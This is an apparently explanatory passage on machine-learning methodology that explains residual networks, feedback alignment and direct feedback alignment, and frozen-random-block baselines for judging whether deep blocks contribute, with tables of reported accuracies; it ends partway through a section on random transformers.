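# Testing whether the deep blocks of a trained network do useful work

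## What it means for a block to do useful work

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training fits to examples. A deep network applies many layers of computation in sequence, and most modern designs repeat a single kind of layer, the block, dozens of times. The language models behind chatbots have this structure, as do many image classifiers. The number of blocks is the network's nominal depth. Every block uses memory, computing time and training effort, so engineers have good reason to find out what each one contributes. The network's accuracy does not show this, because the layers at its two ends, or a few of its blocks, may produce most of that accuracy. Researchers have devised several tests to find out which blocks do useful work. These tests can give conflicting results for the same network because "useful" has more than one meaning.

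### A residual network, step by step

In a plain network, each layer replaces the signal it receives with a new one. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) proposed that layers instead compute a correction and add it to the signal. Networks built this way are called residual networks, and they include nearly all current language models.

The computation starts with an embedding, which turns the input into a list of d numbers, the hidden state h_0. In the small image classifiers of Hao, Wan and Zhai's preprint *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026), the embedding is a linear map, so each of the d numbers is a weighted sum of the pixel values. In a language model, the embedding is a table with one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word).

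The blocks then run in order. Block l takes the hidden state h_l, computes an output f_l(h_l) of the same length, and adds it on:

h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

The contents of f_l vary. Hao and colleagues' simplest blocks contain two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Most language models are transformers, whose blocks have an attention part that moves information between token positions and a feed-forward part that processes each position separately.

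Applying the equation repeatedly gives the final hidden state of a network with L blocks, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derive:

h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + … + f_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

The final state is the embedding plus everything the blocks have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one block adds remains available to all later blocks unless one of them subtracts it.

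Most language models also normalise the input of each block, rescaling its d numbers to a standard spread. In the common pre-LN design (LN stands for layer normalisation), this happens inside f_l and doesn't rescale the stream itself, so the stream can grow from block to block. Later blocks receive only a rescaled copy of the stream, so the size of a block's output matters only relative to the size of the stream. An output of length 1, added at a right angle to a hidden state of length 10, turns that state by about 6 degrees. If the state has length 100, the same output turns it by about half a degree.

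The last step is the readout. In the pre-LN transformers described in the 2026 preprint *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, a final normalisation rescales h_L, a matrix converts the result into one score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An image classifier has one score for each class instead.

Because a residual block adds its output to its input, it can output almost nothing and leave the network working. If f_l(h_l) is close to zero, then h_(l+1) is close to h_l, and the next block receives nearly the same input as it would if the block were removed. A plain network, ignoring the nonlinear functions, is a product of matrices, so a single zero matrix makes the whole product zero. He et al. reasoned that a deeper network should never fit its training data worse than a shallower one, because the extra layers could copy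 their input to their output. Plain layers have trouble learning to do this, so they designed the residual block to copy its input when its weights are close to zero.

### How training reaches the blocks

Designers draw a network's starting weights at random, usually from a narrow distribution around zero. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *DEPTHBENCH*, use a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02 for their language models. Hao and colleagues use 0.01 for the second matrix in each block of their main classifier, which keeps the block's initial outputs small relative to the residual stream. A residual network with random blocks can therefore carry the hidden state from embedding to readout with modest random changes.

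Training then has to solve the credit assignment problem, which *Align, then memorise* (2020) describes as deciding how to change weights deep in the network when only the output and the correct answer are available. The standard solution is backpropagation, described in Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). It computes the error at the output and works backwards by the chain rule, multiplying by the transpose of each forward weight matrix, W^T. Every layer thus receives the exact gradient, the direction in which changing its weights alters the error fastest. In a residual network, the gradient also has a second route, which bypasses the blocks. Kaiming He and colleagues showed in 2016 that the gradient at any block equals the gradient at the end of the stack multiplied by the sum of one and a term that runs through the later blocks.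 Because of the "one", the embedding can learn even when the blocks between it and the readout do nothing.

Backpropagation is hard to reconcile with biology because the backward path needs an exact copy of the forward weights. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) replaced W^T with a fixed random matrix B, a method they called feedback alignment (FA). The error still travels back one layer at a time. For an output error e, the signal Be pushes the weights in a helpful direction as long as it lies, on average, within 90 degrees of the backpropagation signal W^T e. With random weights, the angle starts at about 90 degrees, so Be initially gives no guidance. The angle shrinks during training because the forward weights become roughly aligned with B.

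*Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nøkland, 2016) introduced direct feedback alignment (DFA), which also stops passing the error back layer by layer. In a network with two hidden layers, backpropagation gives the lower layer W_2^T times the signal of the layer above, and FA gives it B_1 times that signal. DFA gives it B_1 e, the output error after one random projection. All three methods also multiply by the slope of the layer's nonlinear function. With DFA, the layers' signals can be computed in parallel, but the projection does not reflect how later layers use a layer's output. The readout can still learn from the exact gradient, as it does in Hao and colleagues' experiments. So in a network trained with FA or DFA, the deep blocks may have learned something, or the readout may only have learned to use whatever they produced.

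### Why accuracy does not locate the work

If every block outputs zero, the residual equation gives h_L = h_0, and the network is still a classifier, made up of only the embedding, one normalisation and the readout. With a linear embedding of the pixels, each class's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, apart from the rescaling. Such a score cannot detect a wheel wherever it appears, but it can use a blue upper half as evidence for an aeroplane, and such rules will classify a fair number of photographs correctly.

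Elhage and colleagues describe a "zero-layer transformer", which multiplies a token by the embedding matrix and the result by the readout matrix. It has no blocks to move information between positions, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. At best, it can reproduce how often each token follows another, which is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack". Every transformer contains this direct path from embedding to readout, however many blocks it has, so some of its correct predictions may depend little on the blocks.

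Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network's deep blocks help or hurt. Suppose a classifier gets 60% of its answers right on ten equally common classes, where guessing would get 10%. The deep blocks may have supplied most of that 50-point gain or none of it, or the embedding and readout might have done better without them. Hao and colleagues raise this objection to the usual evidence for FA and DFA.

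### Four meanings of "useful"

The claim that a network's deep blocks are useful can mean that training improved them over random weights, that the trained network depends on them, that they compute something the other blocks do not, or that a network with them beats a shallower one that uses the same amount of compute. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as a hypothetical network shows.

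The network sorts small photographs into ten equally common classes and gets 60% right. Its embedding and readout pick up colour. Between them are four blocks, A, B, C and D, of which C and D are the deep blocks. Block A tells cats from dogs and writes the result to two coordinates of the hidden state, one for each animal. Blocks B and C both detect wheels, using the same information in the stream. Block D swaps the cat and dog coordinates. The readout trained with block D in place, so it reads the swapped coordinates correctly.

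In one sense, a block does useful work if training improved it over random weights. This can be tested against a frozen-block baseline, a copy of the architecture whose blocks keep their random initial weights while the embedding, normalisation and readout train. If the baseline reaches 40%, training the blocks added 20 percentage points, but that figure covers all four together. To judge C and D, an experimenter would freeze only those two and train everything else. Blocks A and B would still learn to separate the pets and find the wheels, and the readout, with no exchange to undo, would learn the coordinates in their original order. Accuracy would return to about 60%, so C and D are useless in this sense, even though the stack as a whole is useful.

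Dependence is a property of one particular set of trained weights, so testing it involves no retraining. The experimenter either ablates a block in the trained network, by removing or replacing it, or resets its weights to random values, and then measures the damage. Without block D, the readout labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats, and accuracy falls from 60% to, say, 50%. Without block C, nothing changes, because block B still supplies the wheels. The network therefore depends on D, even though a network trained without D would be just as accurate. The readout adapted to D during training, so the drop in accuracy reflects that adaptation as well as any real contribution from D.

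Blocks B and C show a weakness of removing blocks one at a time. Skipping either is harmless, but skipping both makes the network misclassify many cars and trucks. Removing blocks jointly is therefore one way to test whether a block computes something the others do not. Another test is to delete an early block's output from what the later blocks receive and measure how much their outputs change, which shows whether they build on the earlier result. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) applies causal interventions to pretrained language models for this purpose. In the invented network, block C fails both tests because it duplicates B and its output stays the same when B's is removed. Block D passes both because no other block performs the exchange and its output changes when block A's is removed. Yet the exchange doesn't help the classifier, so a block can compute something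 new that builds on earlier results without being useful.

For someone choosing an architecture, the comparison with a shallower network that uses as many parameters or as much computation may be the one that matters. Wang and colleagues point out that adding layers at a fixed width increases both, so a gain might come from size alone. The appropriate test is to train separate networks at different depths while holding parameters or computation fixed. The number of weights in the blocks grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so a two-block version of the invented network could be about 1.4 times as wide with the same number of block weights. The embedding and readout would also grow a little, and a careful comparison has to allow for that. If the wider network reached 62%, the deeper one would have done worse. That could happen even if C and D had each detected something of their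 own, since two wide blocks can sometimes compute what four narrow ones do.

The same ambiguity affects any count of working blocks. Effective depth is the number of blocks that do work by some stated measure, so it means little until the measure is known. Wang and colleagues use a related term, effective computational depth, for the sequential computation a model can exploit through successive layers. They measure it by the benefit of additional layers or iterations under a controlled compute budget, which is close to the equal-cost meaning and quite far from a count based on ablation. The invented network has a nominal depth of four. Its effective depth is two if we count the blocks whose individual removal lowers accuracy, which are A and D. It is also two if we count the blocks that have to be trainable for the network to reach 60%, but these are A and either one of the wheel detectors.

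## Comparing a trained network with one whose blocks stay random

The frozen-block baseline keeps a network's blocks at random weights and trains only the embedding, normalisation and readout. Comparing the trained network with this baseline shows whether training improved the blocks over random weights. Hao and colleagues turned this comparison into a fixed procedure, mainly to check claims about FA and DFA. Similar controls are as old as FA, but most leave more of the network untrained, which makes them easier to beat.

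### Earlier controls

Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, compared feedback alignment (FA) with shallow learning, in which only the output weights change. Their simplest task was to imitate a linear function with 30 inputs and 10 outputs. Shallow learning hardly reduced the error, while FA reduced it as fast as backpropagation.

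Frenkel, Lefebvre and Bol (2019), in *Learning without feedback*, ran the same control on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They used a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and averaged the results over ten trials. With random hidden weights and a trained readout, the network classified 41.2% of the test images correctly. Training the hidden layer as well raised this to 50.6% with FA, 50.4% with DFA and 51.6% with backpropagation. Training the hidden layer with either random-feedback method therefore improved accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

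But that hidden layer takes the pixels as input, so its counterpart in a residual network is the embedding. A residual network could gain 9 points from a trained embedding even if its blocks contributed nothing. When Frenkel and colleagues added a second hidden layer of the same width, accuracy fell slightly under all three methods, including backpropagation. The lead over shallow learning is therefore poor evidence about any layer after the first.

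Another of their comparisons bears more directly on the question about blocks. Their convolutional network passes the image through two layers of small sliding filters and then through two ordinary hidden layers. They trained it with each method, once with the filters fixed at random values and once with the filters trainable. Training the filters helped much only under backpropagation, where accuracy rose from 70.2% to 74.7%. Under FA it rose from 69.7% to 70.1%, and under DFA it fell from 70.0% to 68.6%.

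Nøkland trained a network with three small hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits. Nøkland first froze the first layer at random weights and trained the two above it with backpropagation, which left about 5% of the training images misclassified. Nøkland then unfroze the first layer and trained it with DFA, and the error rose at first, then fell to zero. DFA can evidently improve a random layer, but this was again the layer that receives the pixels, and these are errors on the training images.

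In *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*, Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) trained a six-block transformer language model on Wikipedia articles with direct feedback alignment (DFA) and with backpropagation, and compared both with a shallow baseline. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. The baseline scored over 400, DFA 52.0 and backpropagation 29.8. In the run that scored 52.0, random projections carried the error to the end of each block, and backpropagation handled the layers inside it. When DFA also carried the error to the layers inside the blocks, perplexity was 93.3. Both DFA results are far better than 400, but how much of the difference comes from training the blocks depends on which parts of the baseline were trained. A transformer with frozen blocks and a trained embedding can still learn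 which token tends to follow which, so it would be a harder baseline to beat than one in which only the readout is trained.

*Biologically plausible deep learning* (2019) compared networks with a single hidden layer on digits and CIFAR-10. Those with fixed random hidden weights and a trained readout performed about as well as most of the biologically plausible deep models of the time. A deep model could therefore match the accuracies then in the literature without any useful training of its deep layers, so a harder standard was needed.

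### How the frozen-block baseline works

The experimenter draws the baseline's block weights from the same initial distribution that the trained network started from, and trains the rest on the same data. Subtracting the baseline's test accuracy from the trained network's gives the depth-utility gap:

depth-utility gap = accuracy with trained blocks − accuracy with frozen blocks

Hao and colleagues flag a run if the gap is below 2 percentage points. They describe this threshold as a reporting aid and recommend publishing the gap along with the verdict.

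The baseline, a network whose blocks stay random, has to match the trained network in width, number of blocks, data and training recipe. Otherwise, any other differences could contribute to the gap between them. Hao and colleagues warn that a weak method can look good when compared with an unmatched random network or only with full backpropagation. Their baseline differs from shallow learning because it trains the embedding, which can learn even through random blocks.

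A small gap between the trained network and the frozen-block baseline is evidence of bad training only if good training would have produced a large one. Some tasks don't need trained blocks, and on those even a perfect training method would show a small gap. The test is therefore uninformative for every method unless backpropagation beats the baseline on the same architecture and task.

### Results on small networks

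Hao and colleagues mainly tested ResMLP, an image classifier with a linear embedding. They also tested ViT-Mini, a small transformer that cuts each image into 64 patches and treats them as tokens, and StudentNet, a residual network for an artificial task. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The table gives test accuracy.

| Network and data | Frozen blocks | Backpropagation | FA | DFA |
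|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResMLP, width 512, 2 blocks, CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 60.7% | 34.5% | 29.7% |
| ResMLP, width 256, 4 blocks, CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 61.5% | 40.1% | 30.6% |
| ResMLP, width 256, 4 blocks, CIFAR-100 | 17.8% | 32.1% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| ViT-Mini, width 128, 4 blocks, CIFAR-10 | 57.0% | 79.9% | 16.3% | 25.6% |
| StudentNet, width 128, 4 blocks, artificial data | 90.8% | 79.6% | 41.4% | 69.3% |

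The ResMLP figures are averages over three random seeds, each giving different starting weights, and the training runs lasted 100 passes through the data. For ViT-Mini and StudentNet, the figures for trained blocks come from one seed.

At width 512, FA reaches 34.5% accuracy, more than three times chance, but the copy with random blocks reaches 34.9%. DFA scores 5.2 points below the copy. Backpropagation scores almost 26 points above the copy, so training the blocks can greatly improve accuracy in this architecture when the training signal is suitable.

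On CIFAR-10, FA does better at width 256 with four blocks, where it passes with a gap of 5.2 points. On CIFAR-100, it fails by 4.5 points with the same architecture. Hao and colleagues say the CIFAR-100 verdicts exactly match those on CIFAR-10, but their CIFAR-10 table shows FA passing on this architecture. FA's result seems to depend on the width, the number of blocks and the dataset. Only DFA fails in every setting where the test applies.

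ViT-Mini reaches 57.0% accuracy with its blocks frozen, far more than ResMLP does. Training those blocks with FA or DFA instead lowers accuracy by more than 30 points. The comparison used one seed, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the baseline varied by only about 0.3 points between seeds, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

StudentNet illustrates the precondition. It is trained on 12,800 examples to reproduce the labels that a fixed random network gives to artificial inputs. The baseline with random blocks, which has no embedding and trains little more than the readout, gets 90.8% right. Training all the blocks with backpropagation gets 79.6%. Overfitting may be the reason, since the blocks have about ten weights per training example. Because backpropagation also does worse than the random blocks, DFA's 69.3% can't count as a failure specific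 to DFA.

These results concern plain FA and DFA, and newer variants may do better. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026), another preprint, reports that ResNet-18, a standard convolutional residual network, reached only 1.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with plain FA. Guessing would give 1%, and a linear classifier on the raw pixels reaches 17.7% in Hao and colleagues' experiments, so the accuracy alone is enough to show that training failed. The paper improved the results with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics of each training batch, and Muon, an optimiser that spreads each weight update over more directions. Together they raised ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, from 0.7% to 24.3%. Batch normalisation might also help a network whose blocks stay random, so the improved versions need their own frozen-block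 baselines before anyone can attribute the gain to training the blocks.

### Training only the last blocks

To see which blocks produce the gap, Hao and colleagues trained only the last k blocks of ResMLP and froze the earlier ones. They trained the parts outside the blocks in every run. When k is zero, the network is the frozen-block baseline. Each row below comes from separate training runs with three seeds.

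| Trained blocks | Backpropagation | FA | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 256: none | 38.9% | 35.5% | 34.9% |
| Width 256: last one | 56.5% | 38.2% | 24.4% |
| Width 256: last two | 59.8% | 34.9% | 28.6% |
| Width 256: last three | 60.8% | 39.8% | 29.6% |
| Width 256: all four | 61.7% | 40.2% | 30.1% |
| Width 512: none | 38.6% | 35.9% | 34.9% |
| Width 512: last one | 58.3% | 41.2% | 22.6% |
| Width 512: both | 60.3% | 36.1% | 30.2% |

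Under backpropagation at width 256, training one block raises accuracy from 38.9% to 56.5%, and training all four raises it to 61.7%. Training one block therefore provides 17.6 of the 22.8 points gained, or about 77%. At width 512, training one of the two blocks provides about 91% of the gain.

Going from two trained blocks to three adds 1.0 point at width 256, and going from three to four adds 0.9. Both gains are several times the variation between seeds, but their total of 1.9 points would not meet Hao and colleagues' own threshold. A network can therefore pass the test by more than 20 points even though training half of its blocks makes little difference. Passing shows that training the stack as a whole was worthwhile, but not how much each block contributes.

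The ladder always starts at the readout end, where the training signal is most direct, so it does not show how well the network would do if only the first block were trained. It also keeps the frozen blocks in place, and Hao and colleagues did not test whether a one-block network with the same number of parameters would do as well.

Under FA at width 512, the ladder shows that training only the last block raises accuracy from 35.9% to 41.2%, which would pass the test. Training both blocks brings accuracy back down to 36.1%, which fails. The gap can therefore be close to zero even when training one block helps, because training the other can cancel the gain.

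The training signals fit this explanation. Their agreement with backpropagation is usually measured as a cosine, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at a right angle. In a one-seed run of the same two-block network, the cosine between the FA signal and the true gradient was 0.956 in the last block and 0.034 in the first. FA was apparently training the last block in nearly the right direction and the first in an almost arbitrary one.

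### How much the verdict depends on the baseline

In the row with no trained blocks, accuracy differs between the three training methods at each width, although the architecture is the same and all the blocks are random. This is because each method trains the embedding with a different signal sent back from the output. At width 256, accuracy is 38.9% with an embedding trained by backpropagation, 35.5% with one trained by FA and 34.9% with one trained by DFA.

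In their main comparison, Hao and colleagues subtract the same baseline, 34.9%, from the accuracy of all three methods. The choice of baseline hardly matters for backpropagation and DFA. At width 256, backpropagation's gap shrinks from about 27 points to 23 when measured against its own baseline, and DFA scores below all three baselines.

Whether FA passes depends on the choice of baseline. At width 256, its 40.2% in the ladder is 4.7 points above the FA-trained baseline but only 1.3 points above the backpropagation-trained one, so it passes the first comparison and fails the second. Subtracting the method's own baseline isolates the effect of training the blocks, because the embedding learns by the same rule in both networks. Comparing with the stronger baseline tests whether training the whole network with FA beats training only the two ends with backpropagation, which is the more practical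 question.

At width 512, the difference between FA and the random-block baseline is within the noise. FA scored 0.4 points below the baseline in the main comparison and 0.2 points above it in the ladder. FA's own accuracy in this setting was 34.5% in one experiment and 36.1% in the other, a difference four times as large as the 0.4-point shortfall. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their verdict on FA rests on a small margin. The evidence supports the conclusion that training both blocks with FA brought no clear gain, but not the stronger claim that it made the network worse than leaving them random.

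### What a negative gap means

A gap near zero may mean that the deep blocks are idle, but in ResMLP a clearly negative gap rules this out. If training had left the blocks close to their random starting point, the network would score about as well as the baseline. If training had shrunk their outputs to nothing, the network would be a linear classifier on the pixels, which also scores about as well as the baseline. On CIFAR-100, the linear classifier reaches 17.7% and the baseline 17.8%. When a network scores well below the baseline, as it does with DFA, training must have caused the blocks to change the hidden state in a way that makes the readout less accurate.

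In the DFA column of the ladder, training any number of blocks gives lower accuracy than training none. At width 256, accuracy drops from 34.9% with no trained blocks to 24.4% when only the last block trains, and it recovers only to 30.1% when all four do.

The argument is slightly different for ViT-Mini because its readout receives only one special token, so the blocks have to move information about the image into that token. If the blocks had zero output, accuracy would be at chance. Random blocks evidently move enough information for 57.0% accuracy, and training them with FA or DFA destroyed most of what the readout could use.

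DFA does harm partly because it makes the hidden state grow enormously. Nøkland noted in 2016 that DFA keeps pushing a hidden layer for as long as any output error remains, and recommended nonlinear functions with bounded output. Hao and colleagues instead added a penalty on the squared length of each block's output. With a strong penalty and 30 passes through the data, DFA reached 36.0% at width 256, about 1 point above the 34.9% baseline, so controlling the growth removed the harm but left little benefit. The penalty also lowered backpropagation's score from 58.5% to 53.2%, so the 1-point gain may understate what DFA could do with a gentler way to limit the growth.

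### Why agreement with the gradient cannot replace the test

Researchers have often relied on an easier test, in which they measure the angle between a method's training signal and the true gradient and take agreement as a sign that the layer is learning. Lillicrap and colleagues plotted this angle for FA in 2014. *Principled Training of Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment* (2019) used it to diagnose DFA in convolutional networks, where the cosine was zero in the deep layers and the updates were essentially random. Launay and colleagues trained a network with five attention layers to classify the nodes of a graph. It did worse with DFA than with backpropagation, but they argued from their alignment measurements that it had still learned.

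The argument has a sound basis, but a narrow one. Let g be the gradient of the loss (the training error) at some hidden state, and let a be the signal that FA or DFA supplies there. A small step of size η against a changes the loss by approximately

−η ‖g‖ ‖a‖ cos(g, a)

so a positive cosine means that the step reduces the loss. This holds for one small step at one point, with the rest of the network standing still. During training, all the blocks move at once and take many steps. A block also can't move the hidden state of each example separately, since it has a single set of weights for all of them. Signals that are good for each example on its own may combine into a poor change of weights.

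The cosine is usually averaged over blocks, which can hide values near zero in the deeper blocks. For DFA on the four-block ResMLP, the average is about 0.10, but after one or two passes through the data, the first block had a cosine of about 0.42 while the deeper ones lay between −0.06 and 0.02. DFA's deeper blocks also averaged about zero in networks of every depth Hao and colleagues tried, from 2 to 12 blocks.

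Later in training, the cosine also becomes numerically unreliable. The final normalisation divides out the size of the hidden state, so when that state becomes very large, the gradient with respect to it becomes very small. Software that computes a cosine sets a minimum value for the denominator, typically 10^−8, to avoid dividing by zero. DFA's deepest gradient shrank to about 3 × 10^−9, which is below that minimum, so the reported cosine no longer measured an angle.

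Reporting each block separately and checking the gradient's length would solve both problems. Hao and colleagues therefore asked whether a valid cosine, reported this way, would predict which methods make good use of depth. They built two more training methods as probes, but did not propose either for practical use. State Bridge trains a small extra network to predict the final hidden state from the current one, passes the prediction through the readout, and uses the gradient of the resulting loss as the block's signal. Credit Bridge trains an extra network to estimate a single value for the current hidden state and uses the gradient of that value as the signal. They trained the four-block ResMLP at width 256 with each probe, along with FA and DFA, using the same penalty on block outputs, three seeds and 30 passes through the data.

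| Method | Test accuracy | Cosine in deep blocks | Change in test loss after one small step |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Bridge | 45.3% | 0.322 | −0.00193 |
| FA | 36.9% | 0.423 | −0.00021 |
| Credit Bridge | 36.0% | 0.679 | −0.00043 |
| DFA | 36.0% | 0.152 | −0.00005 |

Credit Bridge has a much higher cosine with the gradient than the other methods, but its accuracy is the same as DFA's and only about 1 point above the 34.9% baseline. State Bridge beats the baseline by more than 10 points with less than half of Credit Bridge's cosine. Choosing between the two by cosine would therefore favor Credit Bridge, which fails the depth-utility test.

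Four methods are too few to establish how cosine and accuracy relate in general, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a high cosine does not guarantee useful blocks. DFA's cosine supports this, because it reflected real alignment that added hardly any accuracy. When Hao and colleagues replaced the feedback matrices of one trained DFA network with new random ones, the cosine fell from about 0.17 to zero, so the alignment was specific to the matrices used in training.

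The last column of the table reports a more direct test of the signals, the change in loss after moving the hidden states a small step in the direction each method prescribes. State Bridge is well ahead on this measure, as it is on accuracy. But Credit Bridge's step lowers the loss more than eight times as much as DFA's, and the two methods end at the same accuracy. The effect of one step therefore seems to be a weak predictor of accuracy after thousands of steps, although Hao and colleagues say that the two measures rank the methods the same way.

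This matters for methods designed to increase alignment. Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues report that DFA fails on deep convolutional networks and performs poorly on transformers. They propose a variant that adjusts each layer's feedback matrix to bring its signal closer to an estimate of the gradient. A high cosine in such a network partly reflects what the method optimises, so only a comparison with random blocks can show whether the trained blocks are better.

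## What random blocks can do without being trained

A frozen-block baseline can score far above chance for two reasons. Its random blocks may change the hidden state so little that the trained embedding and readout account for nearly all of the performance. Alternatively, the blocks may perform a step the task needs, such as moving information between tokens, once training has found an embedding that suits them. What it means to beat the baseline depends on which reason applies.

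### Blocks that barely change the signal

Each block of ResMLP normalises its input and applies two matrices, W_1 and then W_2. The weights in W_2 start out small, so the block's output is also small at first. Hao and colleagues measured a relative update (the length of a block's output divided by the length of its input) of about 0.10 in each block at initialisation. After four blocks, the hidden state differed from the embedding by 0.196 of the embedding's length, and the cosine between the two was 0.981.

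The last two figures follow from the first. The difference h_4 − h_0 is the sum of the four block outputs. If all four pointed the same way, the sum would have a relative length of 0.40. But each block has its own random W_2 with mean zero, so its output has no preferred direction relative to the other outputs or to the embedding. In a space of 256 dimensions, such vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. The squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add, which gives

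||h_4 − h_0|| / ||h_0|| ≈ √(4 × 0.10²) = 0.10 × √4 = 0.20

The sum is also nearly perpendicular to h_0. The two form the short sides of a right triangle with h_4 as the long side, so

cos(h_4, h_0) ≈ 1 / √(1 + 0.196²) = 0.981

This is an angle of about 11 degrees.

Because the stack is so close to the identity (the function that returns its input unchanged), the baseline amounts to a linear embedding, a normalisation and a linear readout. The normalisation divides all the coordinates by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking of the classes, except through the effect of any constant terms. Hao and colleagues therefore call the baseline a near-linear classifier on pixels, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 nearly matches that of a true linear classifier. This match suggests that training gained almost nothing from any nonlinear features the blocks added. The small size of the blocks'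 change to the hidden state wouldn't be enough to show this, because a readout with large weights could amplify those features.

The ResMLP baseline is close to a linear classifier. Backpropagation beats it by more than 20 points, so the trained blocks must be supplying useful nonlinear computation. But that computation might not have to be learned, since random blocks with larger outputs would also be nonlinear.

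Near-linearity may also explain why random blocks beat blocks trained with backpropagation on the artificial task StudentNet. The network that generates the labels uses tanh and matrices that shrink every vector to at most 0.3 times its length. Each input coordinate is typically about 1 in size, so the values entering tanh are mostly about 0.3 or smaller. Tanh barely changes values that small, since tanh(0.3) is 0.291. Hao and colleagues say that a linear readout on random features can solve this task. If the labels are as close to linear as this arithmetic suggests, a linear readout on the raw inputs might do nearly as well.

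### What larger random weights would do

The baseline depends on the initial scale, which is a design choice. The normalisation inside a ResMLP block fixes the length of the vector that enters W_1, so the block's output is proportional to the standard deviation of W_2, whatever the length of the residual stream. If the first block has a relative update of r and the blocks' outputs are perpendicular to the embedding and to each other, four blocks move the hidden state by 2r times the embedding's length, and the cosine between the embedding and the final hidden state is 1/√(1 + 4r²).

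| Standard deviation of W_2 | First block's relative update | Change after four blocks | Cosine with the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 10 | 0.10 |

The top row agrees with the measurements. The other rows are calculated, because Hao and colleagues did not run a frozen baseline at a larger scale. At a scale of 0.05, the random blocks contribute as much to the final hidden state as the embedding does, and at 0.10 they contribute twice as much. Adding depth has the same effect, but slowly. At the original scale, it would take 100 blocks to lower the cosine to 0.71.

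It is hard to predict whether larger weights would raise or lower the baseline's accuracy. They would give the readout nonlinear functions of the image, some of them useful, but would also make the linear signal a smaller part of its input. Training could restore the linear signal's share by lengthening the embedding, since the blocks' outputs would stay the same length. Making the embedding five times as long would change the geometry in the second row back to that in the first. If a baseline with larger weights scored well below a linear classifier, it would probably be because training had failed to find such an embedding.

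### Random layers in convolutional networks

A longer embedding wouldn't help in a plain network, because there is no path around a random layer. Early experiments on such networks gave conflicting results. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues found that random convolutional filters, combined with rectification, pooling and local normalisation, could work almost as well as learned ones. Their networks had two or three layers, and they used a small dataset, Caltech-101.

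In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested whether this would hold for an eight-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They fixed the first n layers at random weights and trained the rest. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more.

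Those near-chance scores could have causes other than random filters destroying the information in an image. With three random layers, the training loss failed to converge, and Yosinski and colleagues thought that other settings might do much better. Their network also used a different nonlinear function from the one in the 2009 work. The trained networks in 2009 may also have overfitted, which would have made random filters look good by comparison. In support of this, Yosinski and colleagues showed that their own network was overfitting only slightly, since going from 1,000 to 1,300 images per class raised its accuracy from 54.1% to 55.2%. With 250 images per class, it reached only 38.4%. The advantage of trained layers over random ones may therefore depend heavily on the amount of training data.

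Another control by Yosinski and colleagues is relevant to every frozen baseline. They trained a network on 500 of the classes, froze its first n trained layers, reset the others to random values and retrained those on the same classes. The new network did as well as the original with one or two layers frozen, but worse with four or five, even though the frozen weights came from a successful network. They concluded that neighbouring layers adapt to each other in ways that the upper layers cannot relearn alone.

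Freezing layers can reduce accuracy even when their weights are good, so part of a depth-utility gap may come from the difficulty of training around fixed blocks. One way to account for this is to freeze the layers in both networks being compared. Yosinski and colleagues did this with layers copied from networks trained on other classes. The copied layers gave higher accuracy than random ones, even when one set of classes was man-made and the other natural.

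Normalisation usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain and adding a learned offset, and a gain of zero removes that coordinate's signal. Training can therefore select among random features without changing the weights that produce them. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the gains and offsets of convolutional networks, froze all the other weights, and still obtained accuracies well above chance. In a ResMLP block, setting all the gains and offsets to zero would make the output exactly zero. If a baseline trains the normalisation inside its blocks, training can adjust those blocks or even switch them off, so a report of the baseline should state which gains and offsets it trained.

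### Transformers in which only the embeddings learn

The ViT-Mini baseline showed that random attention can do useful work. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas show how much it can do. They froze the roughly 25 million block weights of a two-block transformer of width 1024 and trained only its token embeddings, position vectors and readout, which had between 90,000 and 630,000 parameters depending on the task.

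The four tasks were adding two numbers modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker in a list of up to 30 pairs, adding two ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses was balanced. The table gives median test accuracy over ten random starts.

| Task | Random blocks, width 1024 | Same, but only the readout trained | Random blocks, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
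|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval from a list | 100% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 27.3% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

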